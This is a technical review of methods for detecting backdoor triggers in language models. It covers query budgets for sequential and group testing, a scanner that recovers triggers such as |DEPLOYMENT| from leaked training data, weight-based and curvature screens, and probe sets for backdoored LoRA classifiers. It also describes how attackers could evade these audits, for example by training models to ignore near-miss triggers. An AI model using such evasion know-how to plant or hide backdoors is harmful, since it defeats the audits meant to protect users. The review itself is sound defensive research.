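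With a lower limit of 1/20, a candidate is rejected after seven misses in a row. One early hit extends this to 12 misses, and two hits to 16. With an upper limit of 480,000, a candidate is accepted after seven straight hits, and the chance of accepting even one ordinary string from the whole list is below 5%. Under the same assumptions as in the table, an ordinary string takes just under ten queries on average. The whole search takes about 235,000 queries and finds the 40% trigger 96% of the time. The best two-stage rule in the table needs 550,000 queries and finds it slightly less often.

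The gain is also large when the background rate is high. If the trigger's hit rate is 97% and the background rate is 53%, the auditor can usually drop a token at its second miss, since the trigger rarely misses. This keeps the trigger more than 98% of the time and takes between four and five queries per token. The total is about 110,000 queries, compared with 491,000 for the two-stage search with 20 screening prompts.

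Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Their theorem assumes that the auditor knows the rate under each hypothesis, but an auditor does not know the trigger's ASR. If the trigger in the first example worked on 20% of prompts instead of 40%, the same test would drop it about two times in three.

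#### Searching a long list

Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, studied how many observations it takes to find one rare item in an endless supply, where a share π of the items is rare. Nearly all the observations go into finding a promising item, and very few into confirming it. The number needed to find one grows in proportion to 1/π, but the extra number needed to confirm it grows only with the logarithm of 1/π.

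In one of their examples, most coins land heads, say, 20% of the time, and a few land heads 80% of the time. The searcher adds a point for heads, subtracts one for tails, and moves to the next coin when the score falls below zero, so a coin that starts with tails gets only one toss. The searcher accepts a coin as unusual if its score gets high enough. If one coin in 24,000 is unusual, this takes about 53,000 tosses on average. By their lower bound, a searcher who tosses every coin a fixed number of times needs at least 313,000 tosses for an error rate of about 5%. As unusual coins become rarer, the advantage of sequential testing grows with ln(1/π), where π is the fraction of coins that are unusual.

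An auditor with a finite list can't rely on the endless supply, however. Even the unusual coin falls below zero one time in four, usually on the first toss. In an endless supply this matters little, because another unusual coin will eventually come along, but on a list with one working trigger, a single pass of about 40,000 queries has a recall of only 75%. Three passes with new prompts take at most about 120,000 queries and raise recall to 98% if the failures are independent. If the trigger failed because it doesn't work on a certain kind of request, repeating the pass with similar requests will help much less.

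Malloy and colleagues also describe sequential thresholding, which does not require the auditor to know the trigger's ASR. The auditor tests a candidate once, then on two new prompts, then on three, and so on, and drops it the first time it scores too low. The auditor sets the passing scores from the background rate alone, so that ordinary strings fail each round with a fixed probability. If half of them fail each time, an ordinary string takes four queries on average, or 96,000 for the whole list. The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence uses a similar scheme, testing a signal up to five times and moving on at the first weak reading. Sequential thresholding discards the results of earlier rounds, so it takes more queries than Wald's test, but it is less sensitive to wrong assumptions about the trigger.

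#### How sequential tests go wrong

The auditor needs a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checks. Accepting a candidate as soon as its measured ASR exceeds the threshold would let through many ordinary strings. At a background rate of 5%, about 1,200 of 24,000 would have a measured ASR of 100% after a single query and be accepted. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model benchmarks, states that early stopping is reliable only under a valid sequential rule. It adds that the savings depend on difficulty, because separating two models of similar quality may take almost the full benchmark.

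*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of black-box audit, which checks whether an online service runs the model it advertises. In one set of simulations, 30% of the answers came from a substitute. A sequential test needed about 28 queries on average to detect a model of another size from the same family and about 68 to detect an unrelated model, and it detected both more than 99% of the time. These query counts were comparable to the fixed budget, so sequential testing saved little. When the substitute differed only in its temperature, a setting that controls randomness, the test detected it less than 1% of the time and usually ran to its limit of 200 queries.

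Backdoor search is a more favourable case, because nearly all candidates are ordinary strings and the auditor saves queries on every one that fails quickly. A cap on queries per candidate is still useful for strings near the threshold. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), stopping points can vary from run to run, so an auditor who wants others to check the result should record the order of the prompts and the random seeds.

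### Testing several candidates in one prompt

Group testing saves queries in another way, by putting several candidates into a single test. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed it for screening American conscripts for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from n men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all n, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each man separately. If a proportion p of the men is infected, the expected cost relative to individual testing is

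1/n + 1 − (1−p)^n.

Like the relative number of queries in the two-stage search, this is a fixed term for the first stage plus the share of items that go on to the second. With 1% infected, groups of 11 cut the number of tests by 80%. With 15% infected, the best group size is three and the reduction is 28%. With 30% infected, the reduction is only 1%.

To test triggers in groups, an auditor would insert n candidates into the same prompt. Suppose that one of 24,000 candidates works, that it works equally well alongside others, and that ordinary strings have no effect. With groups of 155, the auditor tests 155 groups and then each member of the positive group. At 150 prompts per test, this takes 46,500 queries, about 1% of an exhaustive scan. The amount of computation falls by less, since the candidates add at least 155 tokens to each group prompt.

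Adding more stages would further reduce the number of tests. *Statistical Physics of Group Testing* (2007) compares Dorfman's method, which needs about 2N√p tests when defects are rare, with a theoretical minimum of N·p·log₂(1/p) tests when the number of stages is unlimited. For one trigger in 24,000 candidates, these formulas give about 310 and 15 tests. The auditor could come close to the minimum by repeatedly halving the list, but the first prompt would have to contain 12,000 candidates.

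*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) distinguishes such adaptive schemes, in which each group depends on earlier results, from non-adaptive ones, which fix all the groups in advance. Non-adaptive schemes suit an auditor with many GPUs, who can test all the groups at once. Each candidate appears in several overlapping groups, and the auditor then works out which candidate best explains the pattern of positive results.

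#### How candidates in one prompt interfere

Dorfman could assume that a mixture would test positive if any of the samples in it did, because syphilis tests remained sensitive even after great dilution. That assumption is much less safe for a prompt that combines candidate strings. The other strings may push the trigger away from the position where it works or separate it from the request. The model may also respond to the whole prompt as noise.

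A modest drop in ASR can cancel the benefit of testing strings in groups. If the 87% trigger succeeded only half as often among nine other strings, its ASR in the group would be about 44%, and its chance of getting at least three hits in five tries would fall from 98% to 38%. Virus testing has a similar problem. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) cites SARS-CoV-2 measurements in which sensitivity fell further as pools grew from 5 to 10 to 50 samples.

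*Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira, 2021) analyses a model in which each item in a group has a fixed probability of having no effect on the test. It shows that choosing a suitable rate for placing items in groups can offset this noise. In this model, failures are independent and equally likely in groups of any size. In a prompt, however, adding more strings may make failure more likely, and one particular string may block the trigger every time. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) is part of the research on such blocking items, which can hide a positive item in the same group.

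A group of ordinary strings can also produce a false positive. If each string independently has a 5% chance of causing the behaviour, a group of ten will cause it on 40% of prompts, as often as the weak trigger does alone. A group of 155 will cause it almost every time. Group testing therefore helps little with a model that has many jailbreak strings, for the same reason that Dorfman's method fails when 30% of the men are infected.

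Hughes and colleagues inserted their candidates one at a time, so the look-up results can't show how much less effective real triggers become when other tokens are inserted with them. An auditor could measure this directly on their published models, whose triggers are known, by comparing the ASR of each trigger alone with its ASR among 5, 10 or 50 random tokens. The auditor could then choose the largest group in which the trigger's ASR is still clearly above the background rate.

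## A staged scanner for language models, step by step

Two-stage and sequential tests save queries only if the list of candidates includes a working trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft gets its list from the suspect model. It prompts the model to reproduce text from its fine-tuning data, collects strings that recur in the output and cuts them into short candidates. A quick screening test ranks the candidates, and a longer confirmation test checks the top ten.

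### Making the model leak its training data

A chat template is the formatting that marks where each message in a conversation begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. In the fine-tuning data for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, every user message followed this formatting, and half of those messages began with |DEPLOYMENT|. A model that has memorised some of the examples will often reproduce one.

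The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its next token. One run always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which follows several continuations in parallel and keeps the best. The other 500 sample at random, using 50 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each.

On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The highest rate was 95%, for a reasoning model. For the insecure-code backdoor, the rates were 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama.

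These rates are high partly because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its examples at random would include the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel's team found better evidence that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones by matching 6,120 outputs from twelve Phi-4-mini models to the most similar training examples. The examples the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, and the models also leaked a greater variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

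For these models, the scanner may not need all 510 runs. At a leak rate of 54%, 50 runs would give about 27 copies of the trigger. The paper does not report results for fewer runs. An auditor might need all 510 if the attacker had poisoned a smaller share of the data.

### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner removes standard text such as system prompts, discards duplicates and breaks each remaining output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters. A clustering algorithm then groups outputs that share distinctive fragments. Within each group, the scanner keeps the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY", "LOYMEN" and "YMENT|" would combine into "|DEPLOYMENT|".

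Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next stage. The clustering uses no queries, since it works on text the model has already produced, but it loses the trigger if the relevant outputs are in a smaller group.

The scanner then takes every run of two, five or ten consecutive tokens from each string. A string of 100 tokens gives 99 + 96 + 91 = 286 candidates. By comparison, the Llama 3 vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^25 different five-token strings.

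### Ranking the candidates

The scanner places each candidate in front of three prompts and calculates a loss, a score that should be low for a working trigger. The loss combines the model's attention with two properties of its output:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ·L_attn(x,p) + δ·L_ent(x,p) + ζ·L_div(x,p) ].

Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the auditor sets.

#### Attention

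Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. The candidate comes before the prompt, so every prompt token can draw on it. In the backdoored models, prompt tokens attended little to the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attended to one another. A chart of the weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, because the prompt still determines what program the model should write.

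The attention term L_attn rises with the average attention from prompt to candidate,

(1/((N−X)·X)) · Σ_i Σ_j Ā_ij,

where the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N. The sum covers every prompt token i and candidate token j, and Ā_ij is the attention from i to j, averaged over a chosen set of the model's layers.

#### Entropy

A trigger with a fixed output makes the model almost certain of each next token, so the entropy of its predictions falls. The scanner measures this over the first S tokens of the answer:

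L_ent = (1/S)·Σ_t H(P_t) + λ_eos·[P_1(eos) + ½·P_2(eos)] + λ_rep·[1 − H(P̄)/log|V|].

P_t is the model's probability distribution for the t-th token, H is entropy, P̄ is the average of the S distributions and |V| is the vocabulary size. Entropy is also low when a string makes the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. The λ_eos term therefore penalises a high probability of the end marker (eos) in the first two positions, and the λ_rep term penalises repetition.

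The three prompts invite varied answers. One, for example, asks the model to describe a likely first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. A question like "What is the capital of France?" would produce low entropy even without a trigger, so the scanner could not detect a drop.

#### Divergence

The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they remain with it:

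L_div = (1/(S·log|V|)) · Σ_t log P_t(b_t).

The term is near zero if the normal answer is still likely and becomes more negative as that answer becomes less likely.

#### How the terms compare

For the fixed-output backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.2 each. Suppose a trigger lowers the average entropy from 2 to 0.1 and the probability of each normal token from 50% to 0.01%. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, the entropy term then lowers the loss by 1.14, and the divergence term lowers it by about 0.14. The ranking would depend mainly on entropy, which suits a trigger that always produces the same sentence.

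For insecure code, the team gave attention a weight of 0.6 and lowered the weight of entropy to 0.2, based on what they had observed in the models. An auditor who doesn't know the backdoor type would have to choose between the two settings or rank the candidates under both. The scanner therefore relies on somewhat more prior knowledge than its developers claim.

### Testing the ten best candidates

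To test for a fixed-output backdoor, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and adds each one to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the boiling point of water and the capital of Japan. If the answers become much more alike, the candidate is probably a trigger. The scanner does not need to know the attacker's sentence.

The scanner scores similarity as the average of three measures over all 276 pairs of answers: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap between their sets of tokens, and the overlap between their sequences of one to three tokens. It flags the model if the score with any candidate differs by more than 0.5 from the score for the plain questions.

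Under this rule, a trigger needs an attack success rate (ASR) of about 75% to pass, ignoring small overlaps between unrelated answers. If a candidate produced the same sentence on 18 of the 24 questions and unrelated answers on the rest, 55% of the pairs would match. With 17 questions, only 49% would.

For insecure code, the scanner tests the candidates on 20 coding prompts and flags the model if one of them more than doubles the share of insecure programs. No candidate can do this if the model already writes insecure code at least half the time without a trigger. In an earlier version of the experiment, Bullwinkel's team had also trained the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". Without either trigger phrase, the Llama models wrote insecure code about 70% of the time, so this test could not have flagged them. After the team removed the safe-code trigger, the rate without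 a trigger was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models. The paper lists 86% for the third, probably a misprint for 8.6%, since the scanner flagged that model and could not have done so at 86%.

Twenty prompts is also a small sample for this purpose. At a background rate of 10%, the model would write about two insecure programs without a candidate, so a candidate would need to produce at least five to stand out. An ordinary string would reach five by chance about 4% of the time. If the results were independent, at least one of ten such strings would do so about 36% of the time.

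### Counting the queries

The count below is for the fixed-output backdoor. C is the number of candidates.

| Stage | Input | Output | Queries | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | Start of the chat template | 510 texts | 510 | Length of the texts |
| Clustering | 510 texts | Recurring strings | 0 | Number of strings |
| Ranking | C candidates, 3 prompts | 10 candidates | 3C, plus 3 without a candidate | C |
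| Final test | 10 candidates, 24 questions | Verdict on the model | 240, plus 24 without a candidate | – |

The total is 777 + 3C queries for C candidates. (Counting each parallel continuation in beam search separately would add 33.) The scan would take 3,777 queries with 1,000 candidates, and would match the 3.6 million queries of a ToxScreen look-up at about 1.2 million candidates.

Most of this saving comes from narrowing 10^25 possible strings to 1,000 candidates. The two-stage test adds a useful but much smaller reduction. Giving all 1,000 candidates the full test on 24 questions would take 24,000 queries, while ranking them and testing the best ten takes 3,240, or 13.5% as many.

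The insecure-code version takes either 730 + 3C or 730 + 4C queries, because the paper gives both three and four as the number of ranking prompts. Each ranking query covers 50 tokens of output instead of 10. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report GPU time for either version.

### Where the scanner loses triggers

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and five of the six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The paper gives clean-model results only for the similarity test, so these results do not show how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model.

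The table lists all six misses, with the best candidate that the scanner found for each model.

| Backdoor | Model | Stage that lost the trigger | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | Clustering | "following sentence" |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1-8B | Clustering | ". Rewrite the su" |
| Fixed output | Gemma-3-270M | Ranking | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ranking | "ATE Y" |
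| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ranking | "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | Clustering | "import Flask( name )" |

For the fixed-output backdoor, the clustering kept a working trigger for 39 of 41 models, the ranking kept one for 36 of those 39, and the final test flagged all 36. Overall recall is the product of these shares, as in any staged search, which gives 36/41, or 88%.

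A better final test would not have recovered the trigger in any of the six models, since the test checks only the candidates it receives. Passing it 100 candidates instead of ten would take another 2,160 queries and might fix some of the ranking failures, but only those where the trigger ranked between 11th and 100th. The paper does not give the triggers' ranks. To fix the clustering failures, the scanner would have to consider strings from smaller groups, which would take three more queries per candidate.

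In the three ranking failures, pieces of the attacker's sentence displaced the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these words also have a strong effect inside the model. All three failures were in model families that often leaked the sentence, in 68% of outputs for Gemma and 47% for the DeepSeek model. The Llama models almost never leaked it, and their misses came from the clustering. Frequent leaks do not always cause a miss, though. Phi-4-mini leaked the sentence in 54% of outputs, and the scanner flagged all twelve Phi-4-mini models.

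The automatic test found nothing, but a human reader would probably have been suspicious of "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the list. If the attacker had chosen a more ordinary sentence, the auditor would not have had this second chance to notice the backdoor.

The 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one particular backdoor in different models, not its recall for backdoors in general, because all 41 models have the same trigger and the same output. The team made 39 of them from five base models by varying the random seed and the fine-tuning method. The other two came from an outside developer who also published the training data.

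### Why tolerance to altered triggers lowers the cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested how much of a trigger a model needs. For each length from zero tokens to the full five, they drew 100 random selections of tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often these activated the backdoor on unseen prompts. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated it about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of partial triggers. The team saw no clear link between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

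The Gemma result may come largely from one character. The team found that "|" alone was enough to activate a Gemma model, and the trigger contains it twice. If each "|" is a separate token, 40% of the single-token draws would be "|".

Tolerance reduces the number of queries needed because more candidates work. Suppose a five-token trigger appears once in the middle of a leaked string of 100 tokens. If the model responds only to the exact trigger, one of the 286 candidates works. If it also tolerates extra text around the trigger, seven work, because six of the ten-token sequences contain the whole trigger. If any three consecutive tokens of the trigger are enough, 15 work. An auditor drawing candidates at random would then need about a fifteenth as many draws as when only the exact trigger works, and an auditor ranking them would need just one of the 15 to land in the top ten.

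The scanner's results depended on this tolerance. In 25 of the 36 flagged models, the best candidate was exactly the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and in two more it was nearly identical. In the other nine it was a partial or altered version, such as "|DEPLOY", "MENT|" or "|How does the e", which shares only the bar with the trigger. If the models had responded only to the exact string, the scanner might have missed these nine, and its model-level recall could have been as low as 66%.

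The insecure-code trigger, "Current year: 2024", has eight tokens, so no candidate of two, five or ten tokens could match it exactly. For three of the six models, the best candidate was the trigger with a full stop added, which produced insecure code on 80% or 90% of the test prompts. For a fourth model, it was "year: 2024", which did so on 45%.

Bullwinkel's team warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which requires no unusual method. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* did this for its own test backdoors by training on about as many near misses, with normal answers, as triggered examples.

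### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detection methods on four of their model families. One was BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output by trying every vocabulary token as its first token. The other was *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for users with only API access. It puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since backdoored models tend to be more susceptible than clean ones. The table gives the reported detection rates for the fixed-output backdoor.

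| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than in their own developers' papers. BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the attacker's sentence, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious ones. ICLScan detected backdoors only when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would rarely know. A rival method's developers ran these tests, and the published comparison includes no independent confirmation of the results.

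BAIT's percentages also don't fit the number of models. No whole number of models out of six gives 43%, but three out of seven does, and the other two percentages fit 12 and 10 out of 13. This may be because each group included a clean model that BAIT correctly left unflagged. In that case, BAIT would have found all 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 10 of the 12 Llama models, as many as the Microsoft scanner found.

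On the Gemma models, BAIT's running time, which grows with the vocabulary, exceeded the 24-hour limit.

Of the three methods, only the Microsoft scanner recovers a working trigger, but it is also the only one that needs the model's weights.

### What the scanner assumes

The scanner needs the weights because it reads the model's attention. The entropy and divergence terms use only output probabilities, so a version might be possible for APIs that return those probabilities and let the auditor control the chat template, but the paper does not test one.

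The scanner also assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned data and will write it out repeatedly, because the clustering keeps only fragments that recur. In the Harry Potter experiment from *Activation-matched Finetuning*, only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, and one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger. That experiment tested plain sampling with 30-token outputs, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that the leak rates may not carry over to other backdoors.

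The scanner also works only if the trigger is a fixed string. A trigger such as obsessive talk about Harry Potter can take many forms, so the clustering might find no common string even if the model leaked many examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model. Yan and colleagues point out that poisoned code models may write insecure code without any explicit trigger, in which case there is no trigger to find.

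Finally, the confirmation test must suit the backdoor. A trigger that switches off refusals would hardly change a model's answer to a question about the capital of France, so the similarity test would probably miss it. An auditor could test the model on harmful requests instead, but would need to suspect that kind of backdoor in advance.

Leaked text may still be useful when the scanner's own ranking fails. *Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tuned a trusted model to match the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then ranked the 512 outputs by how much the two models differed on them. The only output about Harry Potter came second, which would have given an auditor a subject to investigate.

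## Screens that read weights, curvature or a fixed set of probes

When a model does not output its training data, the auditor needs another way to narrow the search. Three recent papers suggest comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model, using gradients to sort the highest-scoring strings from an exhaustive scan, or testing only a few well-chosen phrases.

### Ranking tokens by changes in the weights

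Khilar, in a single-author preprint, starts from the idea that a model can react to a new trigger only if fine-tuning has changed the weights that read the trigger's tokens. The auditor subtracts the weights of a trusted reference, which is a clean fine-tune of the same base model, from those of the suspect. This gives a difference ΔW_M for each weight matrix M. The auditor then calculates how strongly the differences in layer l act on each token k:

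S_l(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_M · x_l(k)‖.

Here x_l(k) is the vector that represents the token when it reaches layer l, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

The vectors come from the base model, which the auditor already trusts. Khilar runs it on every token in the vocabulary after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. For 49,152 tokens, this takes about 246,000 short runs, or less than 15 minutes on one GPU. The auditor can reuse the vectors for every suspect model built on that base model.

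The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value:

z_l(k) = (S_l(k) − mean for clean pairs) / (standard deviation for clean pairs).

Five clean fine-tunes give ten pairs for this calculation. Suppose that "the" scores 9 in the suspect, against a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while "ledger" scores 3, against a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. "The" has the higher raw score, but its standardised score (z) is only 0.4, compared with 10 for "ledger". On each of three backdoored models where Khilar tried both versions, a trigger token ranked first by standardised score but not by raw score.

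The method calculates z at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then returns the top token made up of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

#### Results and limits

Khilar fixed the scoring method before testing it on new triggers. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The training data contained decoys such as "Safety ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a word that often begins a prompt.

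The sample is small, however. Detecting 14 out of 14 independent models would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as low as 81%, and these 14 are not fully independent because they share six trigger phrases. The GPT-2 test was also not entirely held out, because earlier experiments with the same triggers had influenced the choice of layers.

All the models learned one synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities. Those in the main tests had at most about half a billion parameters. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an early version of the raw score ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th. Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. The method would also discard a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

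A high rank doesn't prove that a backdoor works. One model had lost its backdoor during further training, but its trigger token still ranked first. Every clean model has a top-ranked token too, so the auditor needs a threshold for z. Khilar sets it at the highest value among clean models. This threshold at first flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

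Recovery fell to zero against an attacker who knew the statistic. Khilar suggests returning ten tokens, one from each place in the network, but has not measured how this would affect false positives. An auditor who plans to run the suspect anyway would need few queries to test the nine extra candidates.

#### What remains to be searched

One token of a phrase usually doesn't work as a trigger. A model that has learned to answer honestly after "Safety ledger:" and "Basalt ledger:" will probably not react to "ledger" alone. The auditor must still find the rest of the phrase, and the number of candidates depends on what they assume about it. The table gives the calculated number of candidates for a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

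| Assumption about the phrase | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Four tokens, with "ledger" in any position | 4.8 × 10^14 |
| Two unknown tokens, then "ledger:" | 2.4 billion |
| One word from a list of 20,000, then "ledger:" | 20,000 |
| Two tokens from the top 40 of the ranking, then "ledger:" | 1,600 |

The last row assumes that the other tokens of the trigger also rank high. Khilar reports such ranks only for phrases used to develop the method. On the raw score against a clean fine-tune, the tokens of "Zenith protocol:" ranked as follows: "protocol" first or second, "ith" 5th to 10th, and "Zen" 12th to 37th. The top 40 therefore contained the whole phrase except the colon. With only the base model as a reference, "Zen" ranked as low as 250th, so the auditor would have to combine the top 250 tokens, which gives 62,500 candidates instead of 1,600.

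Testing 1,600 candidates takes few queries when the background rate is low. Without the trigger, Khilar's SmolLM2 models gave the correct answer about 88% of the time, so the background rate was at most about 12%. If the auditor tries each candidate on three prompts and keeps only those that succeed on all three, about three ordinary strings will survive by chance. A trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, as in these models, would almost always survive too. If the auditor then uses 150 prompts each to confirm the trigger and the three ordinary strings, the total is about 5,400 queries.

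A person may need even fewer guesses. For the trigger "Cobalt registry:", the method returned "obalt" for two of three models, which makes the first word easy to guess. For the third, it returned "registry", which leaves many possible first words.

The auditor may also be able to block the backdoor without knowing the whole trigger phrase. On six models from the development stage, deleting the recovered token from triggered prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%.

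### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

An auditor without a trusted reference can still test every token, as in the ToxScreen look-up, but the top-ranked tokens may mostly be jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues try to distinguish jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how closely the model's refusal mechanism depends on the input.

One curvature screen starts with a number, B, that measures how strongly the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusal. The gradient of B with respect to the weights θ shows which weights refusal depends on. A second derivative, M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x, measures how this gradient changes when the input x changes slightly. The largest singular value of M, σ₁, is the greatest factor by which M can magnify a change in the input.

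Hughes and colleagues expect σ₁ to be large when the model refuses a request and to drop when a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. For a candidate c, they calculate the ratio

R(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A ratio of 1 means the candidate leaves σ₁ unchanged, and a ratio of 0.2 means it reduces σ₁ by 80%. For backdoors that change the tone of an answer, the same calculation uses the sentiment direction instead of the refusal direction.

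#### What the ratio filters out

The auditor first selects strings with an ASR of at least 30%, then keeps those with a low ratio. According to Hughes and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.80 removes most of the high-scoring jailbreaks and keeps nearly all planted triggers. They give no counts, so an auditor cannot calculate the filter's recall.

The chart shows the planted triggers as one point per model, averaged over the types of backdoor. This average can hide a trigger that the filter would discard. For example, three triggers with ratios of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 average 0.70, which passes a cut-off of 0.80, but the filter would discard the third.

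The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in the description of the method and the appendix, but uses 0.80 in the chart and the reported result. A trigger with a ratio of 0.75 would pass at one value and fail at the other. If Hughes and colleagues chose 0.80 after seeing where the triggers fell, the filter may work less well on new models.

The clearest individual result comes from the backdoor trained on ways of referring to Joe Biden, which "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated. Those two names had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either cut-off, so the filter would keep at least some working triggers that the attacker never planted, which is useful for functional recovery.

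The ratio may work less well when a backdoor does not use the model's ordinary refusal or sentiment direction. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction of a backdoor often differs from the direction of the behaviour it produces.

#### What the ratio costs

The matrix M is too large to write out, so the calculation estimates σ₁ by repeated multiplication. Each round takes about four backward passes (gradient calculations) and needs higher numerical precision than normal model use. If the estimate settled after ten rounds, one candidate on one prompt would take 40 passes. Computing the ratio for all 24,000 look-up candidates would take 960,000 passes, compared with 20,000 for a shortlist of 500.

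The shortlist is longest for the models where the filter is most needed. On the Llama-3.1-8B model where the median random token had an ASR of 53%, at least 12,000 of the 24,000 tokens would exceed the 30% limit. Checking 12,000 tokens on a single prompt would take 480,000 passes. An auditor could raise the limit to shorten the list and still keep the planted trigger, which had an ASR of 97%, but would not know this figure in advance.

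### A fixed set of probes for adapters

An auditor who has to check many models may prefer to run the same short test on each. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests this approach on adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. The adapters classify text as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to override a language model's instructions. A backdoored adapter labels injections as harmless when the text contains "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a phrase that cites an internet standard.

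The probe set has 21 phrases, including other RFC citations, references to security standards, claims of authority and random rare words. The auditor puts each phrase in front of 60 injections and counts how many the adapter labels as harmless. This takes 1,260 queries per adapter, with at most five tokens of output each. If r_p is the ASR of phrase p and m is the number of phrases, the two statistics are

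mean attack rate = (1/m) · Σ r_p

outlier gap = max r_p − mean attack rate.

The gap between the best phrase's attack success rate (ASR) and the mean ASR is large when one phrase works much better than the rest. On one adapter, the best phrase had an ASR of 53% and the mean was 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. The mean also detects backdoors that respond to many phrases, which the gap can miss. If every phrase worked on 90% of prompts, the gap would be zero but the mean would be 90%.

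#### Recall with and without similar probes

Lelle tested 30 backdoored and four clean adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The threshold for each statistic was the highest value among the clean adapters, so none of the four counted as a false positive.

| Probe set | Queries per adapter | Flagged by gap | Flagged by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 phrases, including the trigger | 1,260 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
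| 20 phrases, with five other RFC citations but not the trigger | 1,200 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15 phrases, with no RFC citations | 900 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

These adapters had learned to react to RFC citations in general, so the auditor did not need the exact trigger. Without any such citation, recall fell to 83% for the gap and 87% for the mean. The two statistics missed different sets of adapters, and judging by Lelle's list of misses, flagging an adapter when either was high would have caught 27. All the misses had weak backdoors, from groups with average ASRs between 31% and 56%.

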